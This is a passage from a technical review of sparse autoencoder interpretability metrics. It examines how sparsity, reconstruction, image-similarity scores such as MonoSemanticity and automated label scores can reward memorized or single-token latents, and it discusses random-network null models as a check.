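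The 0.71 can't be attributed to L0 alone, since L0 is only one of three components. When Zhang and Wang tested sparsity by itself, controlling for width and architecture, 3.4% of 88 correlations with coherence were statistically significant at the 5% level, about as many as chance would produce.

They also found that a dictionary can stay sparse without separating meanings. In what they call feature sharding, several latents write nearly the same direction into the reconstruction but fire in different contexts. In one SAE, one latent fired on "the" and another on possessives such as "whose", and they fired together on only seven tokens. But adding either latent's direction to the network's activations made the same next word more likely, by a similar amount. L0 stays low because usually only one of the two fires at a time. The direction they share seems to have a more general effect than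 the surface form each latent responds to would suggest.

Zhang and Wang propose that a good dictionary should meet five criteria: no redundant latents, complete coverage, one meaning per latent, no dead latents and few active latents per input. A dictionary of stored examples does surprisingly well on these when measured on its own training data. It reconstructs everything, uses one latent at a time, gives each latent a single meaning and has no redundancy unless the data contain near copies. It would fail the test for dead latents, but only because the researchers count a latent as dead if it fires on fewer than one input in 1,000, and every latent in a dictionary of 60,000 stored digits would fire less often than that. The dictionary would pass if only latents that never fire counted as dead.

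Lowering L0 without widening the dictionary causes a different problem. According to *Sparse but Wrong* (2025), an SAE with too few active latents mixes correlated features together, which makes nearly all of its latents noisier and harder to interpret. *MedSAE* (2025) reports a similar effect in a model that matches medical images with text. Latents were generally more specific to one class in sparser dictionaries, but past a certain point they became less specific as sparsity increased.

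Lower reconstruction error doesn't reliably show that a dictionary has learned concepts either. *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) tests boosting, which trains SAEs in sequence, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. The first SAE tended to learn broad features, while the last tended to learn specific features that applied to fewer samples. Reconstruction improved because the later features were narrower.

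### When the network itself stores examples

Networks, like dictionaries, can store whole training examples, as the toy models in Anthropic's *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent* did. Each model has to compress a list of 10,000 numbers, about ten of them nonzero, into a few numbers and then rebuild the list. The simplest models compress it into two numbers, so the researchers could plot the results on a plane.

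With few training examples, the directions for the 10,000 features looked scattered, but the training examples sat at the corners of a regular polygon. The network had given each example its own direction. With 5,000 or more examples, the pattern reversed, with five features forming a pentagon and the network mostly ignoring the rest. In between, the geometry was messy, and error on new data rose before falling again, which is known as double descent.

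For a network trained on few examples, a dictionary with one latent per example would be correct, and its L0 of 1 would reflect how the network represents its data. Someone who looked only for general concepts would find no clear structure.

A network can also store whole examples and general features at the same time. Adam Jermyn, an independent researcher, replicated the general trends, although in Jermyn's networks the change to general features came at 20,000 examples. The networks learned these features once the dataset contained each one about ten times. Jermyn then repeated a single example five times in a dataset of 30,000, and the network stored that example in place of one of its five general features. Language models also see some passages many times in training, so a latent that responds to one frequently copied text could well reflect something the model has actually stored.

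Chris Olah, one of the study's authors, looked for stored examples in a slightly more realistic network with 512 hidden neurons, trained on MNIST. Olah measured how far a single direction could separate each training image from all the others. Most images scored about the same, but a few scored almost 100 times higher, and these tended to be strange-looking digits. Olah calls this "far from conclusive" as evidence of memorization. The measure doesn't use an SAE, so a high score can't come from a dictionary that stored the image on its own.

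### Training the dictionary again

Another way to test whether a dictionary's latents reflect structure in the network is to train the dictionary again and see which latents reappear. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs on the same data in the same order, with different random starting weights. They counted a latent as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with those of a single latent in the other SAE. The two SAEs shared 42% of their latents in Pythia-160M, a small language model, and 30% in the larger Llama 3 8B. Across nine SAEs trained on Pythia-160M, about 35% of latents still appeared in only one. Wider dictionaries overlapped less.

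A latent with a good label may not reappear in another SAE. One latent for abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations had a label score of 0.865 out of 1, but its closest match in the other SAE responded to fragments inside longer words.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2 and found that a latent reappeared in another run about 75% of the time on average, a higher rate than Paulo and Belrose reported. Most latents reappeared either almost always or almost never. The two studies' rates differ partly because this one defined a match by decoder directions alone. It also used smaller dictionaries.

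The latents that almost never reappeared across runs fired less than half as often as the stable ones and usually tracked surface forms. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of their labels, compared with 11% for stable latents. Removing them barely affected the reconstruction or GPT-2's predictions. But together, the unstable latents of one run covered much the same region of activation space as those of another, so they weren't pure noise. Each run seems to divide up that region differently.

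Rare latents are the least reproducible. Another 2025 paper titled *Position*, by Song, Muhamed and colleagues, matched latents across runs on Pythia-160M. Average similarity was 0.51 for the rarest group and 0.96 for the most common. But latents in the rarest group still fired 0.1 to 2.4 times per million tokens, or at least 50 times over the 500 million training tokens, so their instability is weak evidence about latents that respond to only one example.

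Exposing latents that store whole examples requires training a second dictionary on different data. If two dictionaries trained on the same data each stored every example, they would match perfectly, whatever their starting weights, and get the highest possible score for reproducibility.

Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) come closer to this in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* by varying the amount of training data. Using activations from Google's Gemma-2-2B, they compared SAEs trained on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens with a reference trained on 500 million. Reconstruction was often close to the reference even with little data, but most latents did not match the reference's. For one type of SAE, the share that met Paulo and Belrose's standard was 2% at 5 million tokens, 17% at 25 million and 29% at 50 million. For another type, it rose from 28% to 47%. Low overlap doesn't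 prove that the smaller runs memorized their data, since they may have had too little data to settle on a direction. But it does show that good reconstruction is weak evidence that a particular latent would persist if the training data changed.

Ghosh and colleagues also compared activations chosen to be as different from one another as possible with activations chosen at random. The more varied activations gave higher label scores in 79% of matched comparisons, but reconstruction tended to be worse. A dictionary trained on unusual activations can therefore look easier to interpret while representing ordinary text less well.

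## Image similarity scores and features that fire on near-duplicate pictures

L0 and reconstruction error don't measure what a unit responds to. For image models, researchers can check this without labels by measuring how similar the pictures that activate a unit are. If a unit fires only on parrots, its pictures should resemble each other more than those of a unit that fires on both cellphones and rulers. Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025) turned this idea into the MonoSemanticity score (MS) in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*. However, two copies of one photograph resemble each other more than pictures of two different parrots do, so a unit that fires only on such copies can score higher than one that fires on parrots in general.

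### How the score works

First, a second network turns every image into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar images. Pach and colleagues used DINOv2, a general-purpose image model. The similarity s of two images is the cosine similarity of their embeddings, which is 1 if the embeddings point in the same direction.

Next, the unit's activations are put on a scale from 0 to 1:

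ãₙ = (aₙ − min a) / (max a − min a).

Each pair of images then gets the weight ãₙãₘ, which is large only if the unit fires strongly on both. The score is the weighted average of the similarities:

MS = Σ ãₙãₘsₙₘ / Σ ãₙãₘ,

where both sums run over all pairs of different images.

This is the formula in the published paper. The preprint of *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* has the same numerator but divides by the number of pairs. Both versions report the same scores for the best units, but only the published formula can produce them. Under the preprint's formula, a unit could score 0.9 only if its scaled activation averaged at least 0.95 over the whole dataset, but these latents fire on fewer than 3% of images on average. *MonoLoss* (Nasiri-Sarvi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) also divides by the total weight, as does the released code, according to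 *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Benson, Yang and Reichstein, 2026).

The difference matters most for units that rarely fire. Suppose the dataset has 50,000 images, like ImageNet's validation set. One unit fires on two near-identical photos with a similarity of 0.99. Another fires equally strongly on 200 varied dog pictures with an average similarity of 0.5.

| Unit fires on | Published formula | Preprint formula |
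|---|---|---|
| One photo | 0 | 0 |
| Two near-identical photos | 0.99 | 0.0000000008 |
| 200 varied dog pictures | 0.50 | 0.000008 |
| All 50,000 images, at varied strengths | 0.01 | 0.003 |

(For a single photo the published formula gives 0/0, which the *MonoLoss* algorithm sets to 0.)

The preprint formula scores the dog detector about 10,000 times higher than the unit that fires on the two photos, but it scores a unit that fires on everything even higher, because it mostly measures how often a unit fires. The published formula ignores frequency, so recognizing 200 dogs doesn't raise the dog detector's score, and the score drops by half a point because the dogs look different from each other.

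An average can't be larger than its largest term, so the highest possible MS for any dataset belongs to a unit that fires only on the two most similar images. Unit B from the earlier example, which fires on a single image, would score 0. If the dataset contained a near copy of that image and B fired on it too, B would score almost 1.

### Perfect scores in wide dictionaries

Pach and colleagues trained SAEs on the activations of CLIP, a model that matches images with text. Some were BatchTopK SAEs, set to keep an average of 20 latents active per image. Others were Matryoshka SAEs, which also train the first latents in the dictionary to reconstruct the activations on their own, so broad features tend to come first. The expansion factor, the number of latents divided by the dimension of the activations, ranged from 1 to 64.

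CLIP's own neurons never scored above about 0.01. In the BatchTopK dictionaries, the best latent scored 0.57 to 0.73 at expansion factor 1, depending on the layer, and 1.00 in all five layers tested at factor 64. The best Matryoshka latents rose from 0.82–0.86 to 1.00.

The table shows more of the results for BatchTopK dictionaries on CLIP's last layer. The final column is estimated from each dictionary's L0 and width, for 50,000 images.

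| Expansion factor | Best MS | Mean MS | Worst MS | Images per latent, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.57 | 0.12 | 0.01 | 1,296 |
| 4 | 0.78 | 0.19 | 0.01 | 324 |
| 16 | 0.85 | 0.16 | −0.04 | 82 |
| 64 | 1.00 | 0.13 | −0.10 | 23 |

The best score keeps rising and the worst score gets worse, while the mean rises and then falls almost to where it started. One would expect this if the scores were based on fewer and fewer images, because an average of a few similarities varies more than an average of many.

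The negative scores support a firmer conclusion, that at least some latents in the widest dictionaries got their scores from about a dozen images or fewer. Three vectors can point away from each other with an average cosine of −0.5 between pairs, but a larger group can't spread apart that much. For m vectors, in any number of dimensions, the average is never below −1/(m − 1). A latent that fires equally on m images and scores −0.10 can therefore fire on at most about 11 images. If the activations are unequal, the same limit applies to the effective number of images, (Σã)² / Σã², which gives less weight to images that barely activate the latent.

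For the best latents, a score of 1.00 means that the images carrying nearly all the weight have almost identical embeddings. Pach and colleagues show two latents that score 0.9, one for close-ups of koalas and one for hockey, and even those pictures aren't similar enough for a perfect score. The best latents also reached 1.00 at factor 64 when a version of CLIP supplied the embeddings instead of DINOv2. Near-duplicate photos are the most likely explanation for the perfect scores, but this is an inference, because neither version of the paper gives the number of images behind those scores.

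Even if it is right, these latents may not be memorizing individual images. The SAEs trained on ImageNet's 1.28 million training images, about 26 times the size of the validation set, so a latent that fires on two validation images might fire on 50 training images, and those could be varied. The preprint's appendix gives one relevant count, for a Matryoshka dictionary at expansion factor 16. Only 10 of its 12,288 latents fired on fewer than 16 training images, so few latents at that width can be tied to one picture, unless the training set has many copies of it. But a latent that fires on 16 training images would fire on less than one validation image on average, so a latent can easily pass this check and still get its MS from a single pair of validation images.

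Pach and colleagues also compared MS with human judgment. In 1,000 comparisons, crowd workers saw the 16 most activating images for each of two units and chose the set that looked "more similar and focused on the same thing". The majority of three workers agreed with MS 82.8% of the time (79.0% in the preprint). Agreement ranged from 56.6% for pairs with nearly equal scores to 100% for the pairs furthest apart. This is good evidence that MS measures visual similarity, but workers would also choose a set of near-duplicates under these instructions. The study also used dictionaries with an expansion factor of 4, in which no CLIP latent scored above 0.89, so workers never judged latents with perfect scores.

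MS also tends to be lower for broad concepts. In one experiment, Pach and colleagues trained a Matryoshka dictionary with five nested levels on photos of plants and animals. Latents on the first and broadest level had an average MS of 0.06, compared with 0.24 on the last, where a latent's top images also tended to show more closely related species. A good latent for birds would probably score below a good latent for one family of birds. Stricter sparsity also raises MS. A dictionary with about one active latent per image had the highest mean MS, 0.37, but reconstructed only 31% of the variance in the activations. With 50 active latents, the mean fell to 0.07 and the dictionary reconstructed 75% of the variance.

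The strongest evidence that these latents represent concepts comes from changing their values. Pach and colleagues attached a Matryoshka dictionary with an expansion factor of 64 to LLaVA, a chatbot that accepts images. When they increased the value of a latent for pencils, a love poem became a poem about pencils. They then increased each of the first 1,000 latents separately and asked for a one-word description of a blank white image. The similarity between the chatbot's word and the pictures that normally activate the latent rose from 0.212 to 0.259, compared with 0.283 for correct ImageNet class names. However, the first 1,000 latents all belong to the broadest of the dictionary's four groups, so the test leaves out the narrow latents, which are more likely to depend on a few pictures.

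### Training a network to score well

Computing MS pair by pair is slow, so at first researchers used it only on finished dictionaries. Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues found a shortcut. Let u be the sum of a unit's scaled activations, v the sum of their squares, and w the sum of the image embeddings, each scaled to length 1 and multiplied by the unit's activation on that image. Squaring a sum produces every pair twice plus each item paired with itself, so

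MS = (‖w‖² − v) / (u² − v).

This gives exactly the same score in one pass through the data. For 50,000 images, it cut the computing time from 18.8 minutes to 0.9 seconds.

That made MS efficient enough to use in training. The new objective, MonoLoss, computes MS on each batch of images and adds λ(1 − average MS) to the ordinary loss, where λ sets the weight of the added term. The average excludes units that fire on fewer than two images in the batch. In principle, this rewards a unit for no longer firing on any picture that looks unlike the rest, and the added term doesn't reward it for recognizing more examples.

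In SAEs, MonoLoss mostly worked as intended. With a BatchTopK SAE on CLIP, mean MS on the Open Images test set rose from 0.361 to 0.514, while the share of variance reconstructed barely fell, from 0.786 to 0.781. For example, without MonoLoss, one latent fired most strongly on polar bears but also weakly on sports and food. With MonoLoss, the same latent fired mostly on bears at every activation strength.

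Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues also measured class purity, the share of a latent's activating images that belong to its most common ImageNet class. Purity improved in all twelve combinations of image model and SAE type. The largest gain was from 0.152 to 0.723, for a BatchTopK SAE on a vision transformer trained with labels. In one of the weakest cases it went from 0.002 to 0.004.

Purity is precision measured against whichever class best fits the latent, so it also ignores misses. ImageNet's validation set has 50 pictures per class, so a latent with a purity of 0.723 can fire on at most 69 of its 50,000 images. A perfect detector of dogs would have a purity below 0.01, because ImageNet divides dogs into more than 100 breeds. The gain could come from latents that make fewer mistakes, from latents that cover less, or from both. Recall would help separate these explanations, but Nasiri-Sarvi and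 colleagues didn't report it.

Other results suggest that coverage did shrink in some cases. The researchers also applied MonoLoss directly to image classifiers, without an SAE, and compared units with the same MS rank. In ResNet-50, trained further on the small photographs of CIFAR-10, a unit from ordinary training fired on 2,837 images, including frogs, ships and airplanes. Its counterpart from MonoLoss training fired on 73 images, all of horses. CIFAR-10's test set alone contains 1,000 horses, so this unit's recall for horses is at most about 7%. In two comparisons using CLIP, the number of activating images fell from 5,170 to 206 and from 6,181 to 51. Classification accuracy still rose slightly in most settings, by up to 0.6 percentage points on ImageNet.

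These figures come from a modified design. When Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues first applied MonoLoss to a classifier's existing last layer, the model would "overfit on the fixed subset of images" to keep its score high. They suggest this happened because the layer had not originally learned single-concept patterns, and they avoided it by adding a new layer and applying the loss there. This is the most direct report in this literature of a network raising its score by fitting particular pictures, though they give no numbers for the failure.

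Coverage can also shrink across a whole dictionary. For SigLIP2, a model similar to CLIP, nearly 40% of latents dropped to an MS of exactly 0 at the highest λ, which under this algorithm normally means that each fired on at most one test image. The main SigLIP2 results used a lower λ, and the dictionary with the largest purity gain lost few latents this way.

### The same score on a map

In *What's in an Earth Embedding?*, Betti, Ricke and colleagues (2026) applied MS to location encoders, networks that turn a latitude and longitude into an embedding. They trained SAEs on these embeddings and scored each latent by the similarity of images taken at the places where it fires. They also introduced a geographic variant, GeoMS, which replaces the similarity of two images with the closeness of two places. Benson and colleagues, drawing on the released code, give the closeness of places d kilometers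 apart as e^(−d/500).

GeoMS treats photos from neighboring places much as an image similarity score treats near-duplicates. Two photos taken 50 km apart have a closeness of 0.90, whatever they show. Betti and colleagues found that some of the top ten latents were regional but had no single meaning. One fired on pictures of a wedding canopy and a dance scene, both from the Middle East.

Some of the ten latents with the highest visual MS fired on image artifacts around Greenland in a collection of Sentinel-2 satellite pictures. A test for memorized examples would not catch these latents, because they follow a quirk of the dataset. Betti and colleagues reasonably treat finding the artifacts as a useful discovery about the data. But nothing in the score showed that these latents were responding to defects in the pictures rather than to the land.

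### Requiring more images

The simplest correction is to ignore units with too few activating images. Benson and colleagues did this when they applied both scores to AlphaEarth and Tessera, two public datasets that describe each 10-meter patch of land with an embedding. They averaged each latent's activation over patches 640 meters wide and excluded latents that fired on fewer than 20 of these. The best MS in each trained dictionary was then between 0.80 and 0.85. The threshold may not be the only reason there were no perfect scores, since the images and the second network also differed from those of Pach and colleagues.

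A threshold of 20 removes the two-photo unit but also removes rare concepts. In one of the trained AlphaEarth dictionaries, only 464 of 1,024 latents fired on enough patches to get a GeoMS. In the widest CLIP dictionaries, the average latent fires on about 17 to 23 validation images, so the same rule would probably discard a large share of the latents.

Weak activations can also get a latent past the threshold. Suppose a latent fires at full strength on two near-identical photos and at 1% strength on 18 unrelated ones. It passes because it fires on 20 images, but the two photos carry most of the weight. If the other pairs have a similarity of 0.0135, which is typical for DINOv2, the latent scores 0.72, well above the dog detector's 0.5. Applying the threshold to the effective number of images would exclude this latent, since its effective number is only 2.4.

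Neither kind of threshold helps if a dataset contains 20 near copies of one picture, such as successive frames of a video. Merging near copies before scoring would fix this. The two-photo unit would then have only one image left and score 0.

### Replacing the second network

MS also depends on which network supplies the embeddings. The same ordinary CLIP neurons had an average MS of 0.0135 with DINOv2 embeddings and 0.48 with embeddings from a smaller CLIP model. CLIP's embeddings all point in roughly similar directions, so even unrelated images get high similarity scores. In the *MonoLoss* experiments, which also used CLIP to compare images during fine-tuning, the unit that fired on 6,181 pictures of frogs, dogs, deer, cars and other things had an MS of 0.795.

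Filus and Pokuciński (2026), in *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence*, proposed the Tversky Monosemanticity Score (TMS), which needs no second network. It represents each image as the set of SAE latents that fire on it above their average training level. The similarity of two images is the IoU of their sets. A unit's TMS is the average similarity over up to 1,000 random pairs of images that activate it.

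This removes the second network's bias, but near-duplicates still score higher. If two near copies each activate 20 latents and share 19 of them, their similarity is 19/21, or 0.90. Two different dogs that also activate 20 latents each but share only five have a similarity of 5/35, or 0.14. With these illustrative numbers, the two-photo unit scores more than six times as high as the dog detector, compared with twice as high under MS. TMS automatically scores a unit 0 only if no images activate it, and the basic method doesn't set a higher minimum number of activating images.

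Filus and Pokuciński also recommend measuring how much the embeddings of a unit's images vary, as a check against what they call "degenerate coactivations". They treat low variation as a good sign. Embeddings of near-duplicates vary least of all, so a unit that fires on near-duplicates would easily pass this check.

The new score has some practical support. For each image model, Filus and Pokuciński trained 18 SAEs and removed the latent most relevant to a given class. Accuracy on that class fell further in SAEs with a higher average TMS. The correlation was 0.78 for CLIP, slightly better than the 0.72 for MS. For DINOv3, whose embeddings are much less bunched together, MS did slightly better, at 0.88 compared with 0.84 for TMS. These correlations compare whole SAEs, so they don't show whether a particular latent with a high score represents a concept.

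### Shuffled images and random dictionaries

Another approach is to estimate the MS that latents would get by chance. In *Lost or Hidden?*, a study of how networks forget old tasks, Filus, Corizzo and colleagues (2026) shuffled the embeddings so that each image received another image's embedding, and recomputed MS. Most latents scored far higher with the correct embeddings than with the shuffled ones.

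Shuffling shows that a unit's images are more alike than random images, which is also true of near-duplicates. The two-photo unit's score would fall from 0.99 to the similarity of two random pictures, which would look like an excellent result. A separate rule kept such units out of this study by requiring a latent to be active on at least 5% of the training images, or about one whole class in this 20-class dataset.

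Another problem with this baseline is that Filus and colleagues took their embeddings from the same network whose activations the SAE had learned to reconstruct. A latent fires when an activation points partly in a certain direction, so images that activate the same latent tend to have similar embeddings even if the direction is meaningless.

Benson and colleagues tested a stricter baseline that earlier researchers had used on language models. They fixed an SAE's dictionary to random directions and trained only the encoder, which selects the directions to use. Because this SAE has learned no dictionary, any score it gets must come from sparsity and the data.

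They measured scores relative to the uniform level, which is the score of a unit that fires equally on all images. For MS, this level was 0.262. On AlphaEarth, the random dictionary had a mean MS of 0.437, and the three main trained dictionaries had means between 0.463 and 0.472. The random dictionary's gain over the uniform level was therefore 83–87% of the trained dictionaries' gain. On Tessera, it was 64–66%. For GeoMS, the corresponding figures were 69–81% on AlphaEarth and 50–63% on Tessera.

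The trained dictionaries had higher mean scores in every comparison, so the scores contain some information about what training adds. The score of the best latent in each dictionary was less informative. On AlphaEarth, the best MS averaged 0.800 across three random dictionaries and was 0.807 in two of the three main trained ones, within the range of the random results. Pach and colleagues' headline comparison uses this best-latent score. Their improvement over CLIP's ordinary neurons is far too large to dismiss, but these results suggest that much of it could come from sparsity rather than learned concepts. Scoring a random dictionary for CLIP would test this directly.

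Training made a much clearer difference to reconstruction. On AlphaEarth, the trained SAEs left eight times less variance unexplained than the random dictionary did.

Training also seems to have improved coverage. Benson and colleagues looked for latents that responded to one type of climate, such as tropical rainforest or dry savanna, and checked where each latent's 2,000 most active patches were. For the best latents in the random dictionary, 98–99% of the patches lay in a single climate type, compared with 93–96% for the trained ones. The random dictionary was therefore slightly better by this measure, which resembles precision. But on a map, its savanna latent fired in the Sahel and missed the savannas of southern Africa, South America and Australia, while the trained latents covered much more of their climate types.

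Benson and colleagues counted how many of 159 classes from existing maps, such as types of land cover, at least one latent could distinguish moderately well from other land. A trained BatchTopK dictionary covered 140 classes and a random one covered 129, though each figure comes from a single training run. The 64 raw AlphaEarth dimensions covered 151, even though a typical dimension responds to a dozen different groups of classes. A coverage count can therefore capture what a similarity score misses, but used alone it would favor units that respond to many different concepts.

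## High label scores for features of untrained networks

Benson and colleagues tested a score by applying it to dictionaries that had learned no directions. Such a comparison system, which has learned nothing, is called a null model. Among scores used on language models, the auto-interpretability score most needs this test. It measures how well a language model can predict a latent's activity from a written label. When researchers computed it for networks with random weights, many latents still scored well, apparently because a latent that fires on a single word is easy to label.

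### From activating text to a score

*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) describes EleutherAI's labelling pipeline. The pipeline runs 10 million tokens of web text through a network and shows a language model, Llama 3.1 70B, 40 of the snippets that activate each latent. Each snippet is 32 tokens long, with the activating tokens marked and their activation strengths listed. Llama writes a label, which a language model then tests on other snippets.

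The share of latents that rarely fire depends on the choice of text. In a dictionary of about 131,000 latents for Google's Gemma 2 9B, 30% of latents fired no more than 200 times in the 10 million tokens, compared with 15% on text closer to the SAE's training data. In a dictionary of 16,000 latents, about 10% were that rare on the original text. Paulo and colleagues suggest that the larger dictionary learned more latents specific to its dataset, some of which could be dataset quirks.

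There are three common ways to score a label. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) introduced *simulation*, in which a language model reads the label and predicts how strongly the latent fires on each token. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations. In *detection*, the model reads a snippet and decides whether the latent fires anywhere in it. In *fuzzing*, the model reads a snippet with some tokens marked and decides whether the latent fires on those tokens. Researchers report detection and fuzzing scores as accuracy or AUROC, and random guessing gives 0.5 on both when half the snippets are positive.

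Detection and fuzzing became popular because they are cheap. Paulo and colleagues estimate that scoring 100,000 latents with Llama costs $588 by detection, $676 by fuzzing and at least $3,600 by simulation. They also asked people to rate how well labels described snippets of text. Across 81 latents, fuzzing scores had the highest rank correlation with these ratings (0.69), followed by simulation (0.60) and detection (0.59). This agreement doesn't show that the latents stood for concepts, because people rated whether a label fit the text.

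Suppose a latent fires on every occurrence of the word "tasks" and on nothing else. Given the label "the word 'tasks'", a language model will get nearly every question right in all three tests. Now suppose another latent fires on "the" only in recipes, and its label is just "the word 'the'". That label can still do well on fuzzing, where many of the incorrect marks are on other words, but it will do badly on detection because most snippets contain "the". Paulo and colleagues recommend using both scores because they can differ when labels describe the token but leave out the context. Comparing the scores catches this kind of incomplete label, but the "tasks" latent does well on both because its label is correct.

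### Labels for random networks

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied these scores to Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Pythia's developers also released the models' weights from before training. Heap and colleagues compared five versions of each model, which differ in their embeddings (the vectors that represent input tokens) and in their other weights.

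| Version | Token embeddings | Other weights |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | Trained | Trained |
| Randomized except embeddings | Trained | Random, with the trained weights' mean and variance |
| Fully randomized | Random, with the trained embeddings' mean and variance | Random, with the trained weights' mean and variance |
| Untrained | As they were before training | As they were before training |
| Noise control | A new random vector each time a token appears | Trained |

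For each version, the researchers trained SAEs on activations from as many as every layer, and from every fourth layer in the largest model. Each SAE had an expansion factor of 64, kept 32 latents active per token, and was trained on 100 million tokens of web text. The researchers then drew 100 random latents from each SAE and used Llama 3.1 70B to write the labels and perform the fuzzing test.

In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the fuzzing results for the trained and random networks overlapped, while the noise control did little better than chance. Detection results were similar. The researchers found the same pattern when they repeated part of the experiment with a billion training tokens and part with narrower and wider dictionaries.

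The control's low score shows that Llama can't write a successful label for just any latent. In the control, a word has a different vector each time it appears, so a latent can't learn to respond to that word. The random networks give each word the same input vector every time, and that seems to be enough for a high score.

The gap in label scores between trained and random networks was narrower in larger models. Random versions of small models such as Pythia-70M had relatively low scores. Heap and colleagues speculate that scores rose in larger models because their dictionaries were wider, which lets each latent be more specific. However, their results on Pythia-160M were stable for expansion factors from 16 to 128. On Pythia-1B, an SAE with an expansion factor of only 2 and four active latents reconstructed the activations much worse but got similar label scores. Something other than dictionary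 width may therefore explain the effect of model size.

Label scores did fall sharply in the later layers when SAEs for Pythia-1B were trained on only a million tokens. But a good average score alone does not show whether the underlying network has learned anything.

### Measuring how many words a latent responds to

Heap and colleagues expected the trained networks' latents to be more abstract, even where the scores were equal. As a rough measure, they took the text that activates a latent most strongly and computed the share of the total activation that falls on each distinct token. If pₜ is the share for token t, the entropy is

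H = −Σ pₜ log₂ pₜ.

A latent that fires on only one token has an entropy of 0 bits, while one that fires equally on eight different tokens has an entropy of 3 bits.

In the trained networks, entropy rose from layer to layer, so latents in later layers depended less on particular tokens. In the random networks, entropy tended to be lower and did not rise in the same way. The noise control had high entropy throughout because its latents fired on many different words.

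The researchers also plotted entropy against fuzzing score for individual latents in the 6.9-billion-parameter model. In the random networks, latents that responded to more tokens tended to have lower scores. This trend was weaker in the trained network, which also had latents with both high entropy and high scores. These latents respond to many different words, and their labels still predict where they fire. They are the best evidence in the study that training produces more than word detectors, but they can't be seen in the average label scores.

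Heap and colleagues published samples for nine word detectors from the three kinds of random network. Each latent activates on the same token in all three of its strongest examples. One fires on "trainers" whether the text is about tennis coaches, medical simulators or running shoes. Another fires on "Stark" in Starkville, in the name of a lighting company and in Tony Stark. These latents therefore encode a surface form rather than a single training example.

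A latent that fires mostly on one token doesn't always get a good label. The label for the "papers" latent names the word, but the label for the "Stark" latent describes people or things with authority over something. Low entropy therefore only tends to go with high scores.

Entropy can also mislead. A latent for Albert Einstein might fire almost entirely on the token "Einstein" and have an entropy near zero, even though it stands for a concept. A latent that memorized one 32-token sentence with no repeated tokens, and fired equally on every token, would have a high entropy of 5 bits. If its label described the sentence, it would look just like the abstract latents of the trained network.

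### What random networks preserve

The first version of the paper was titled *Sparse autoencoders can interpret randomly initialized transformers*, which many readers took as a criticism of SAEs. Some researchers compared it to a well-known study in which a standard analysis of brain scans found apparent activity in a dead salmon. In several replies in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, commenters blame the scoring method instead. One argues that SAEs on random networks still find single-token latents, which are the easiest kind to label automatically. The same commenter says an SAE on a random network wouldn't find a latent that tracks a token's position in the text, but doesn't report testing this.

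The revised title attributes the problem to the metrics, and Heap and colleagues say explicitly that their results don't show that SAEs fail to learn meaningful features from trained networks. They suggest that the high scores come from structure already in the text, since most words and topics are absent from most sentences. A random network may pass this structure along, in which case the SAE's features correctly describe real structure in the text.

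A simple calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose an input x is a sum of a few directions from a dictionary D, so that x = Dz, where most entries of z are zero. A layer that multiplies x by a random matrix W produces

Wx = (WD)z.

The output is a sum of the same few items, with the same strengths z, written in a new dictionary WD, so an SAE that could find the items in x can often find them in Wx too. Real layers also apply nonlinear functions, so Heap and colleagues tested small random networks on artificial data with 512 features in 256 dimensions. As expected, SAEs needed far fewer active latents to describe the structured inputs than to describe unstructured noise. This difference was much smaller after a random network had processed both, because the network's outputs were fairly easy to describe sparsely whatever the input. Random networks may therefore both preserve structure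 and add some sparsity of their own. Heap and colleagues leave open which effect matters more in Pythia.

If this is right, a high score for a random network's "tasks" latent is accurate, because the latent fires on "tasks", as labeled. But the score isn't evidence that the network learned the concept of a task.

Earlier tests did separate trained networks from random ones. In 2023 Anthropic trained a dictionary on a one-layer transformer with random weights. According to a passage quoted in the forum thread, it contained many single-token latents, such as ones for "span" and "nature", and others that fired on seemingly arbitrary parts of recognizable contexts like computer code. The researchers could not find sensible interpretations for the second group. Heap and colleagues say label scores also distinguished trained from random networks well in that case, which fits their finding that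 the gap is larger in small models.

In the other example, researchers found that SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from transformers trained on chess games than from randomly initialized ones. Heap and colleagues think this is because useful chess concepts, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, aren't necessarily rare in the way that particular words are. Another, simpler reason may be that whether a knight is on a certain square depends on the whole sequence of moves, so a latent that only detects the current token can't track it. A language test using only concepts that depend on earlier tokens would probably separate trained from random networks better than labels written after the fact.

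### Random parts inside the dictionary

A null model can also keep the trained network and make part of the SAE random. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, built three baselines of this kind:

- Frozen Decoder has the same design as Benson and colleagues' random dictionaries, with random directions that never change and a trained encoder.
- Soft-Frozen Decoder lets each direction move during training, but its cosine similarity to its random starting point has to stay at 0.8 or above.
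- Frozen Encoder fixes the random weights that determine which inputs activate each latent, and training adjusts only the activation threshold and the decoder.

They compared these baselines with ordinary SAEs on two layers of Gemma-2-2B and one layer of Llama-3-8B. The dictionaries had 73,728 and 131,072 latents and were trained on 500 million tokens. To score labels, they used GPT-4o-mini to describe 200 latents from each SAE, then ran a detection test on it with 50 activating and 50 non-activating snippets per latent.

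They also used two tests that don't need a written label. Sparse probing picks the latent whose average activation differs most between texts with and without a known property, such as positive sentiment, and measures how well a classifier can detect the property using only that latent. Causal editing replaces some latent values for one word with those for another. For example, swapping values from "Tokyo" into "Paris" should make the model say that Paris is in Japan but still say that people there speak French. The score averages success at changing the chosen fact and at leaving the others unchanged.

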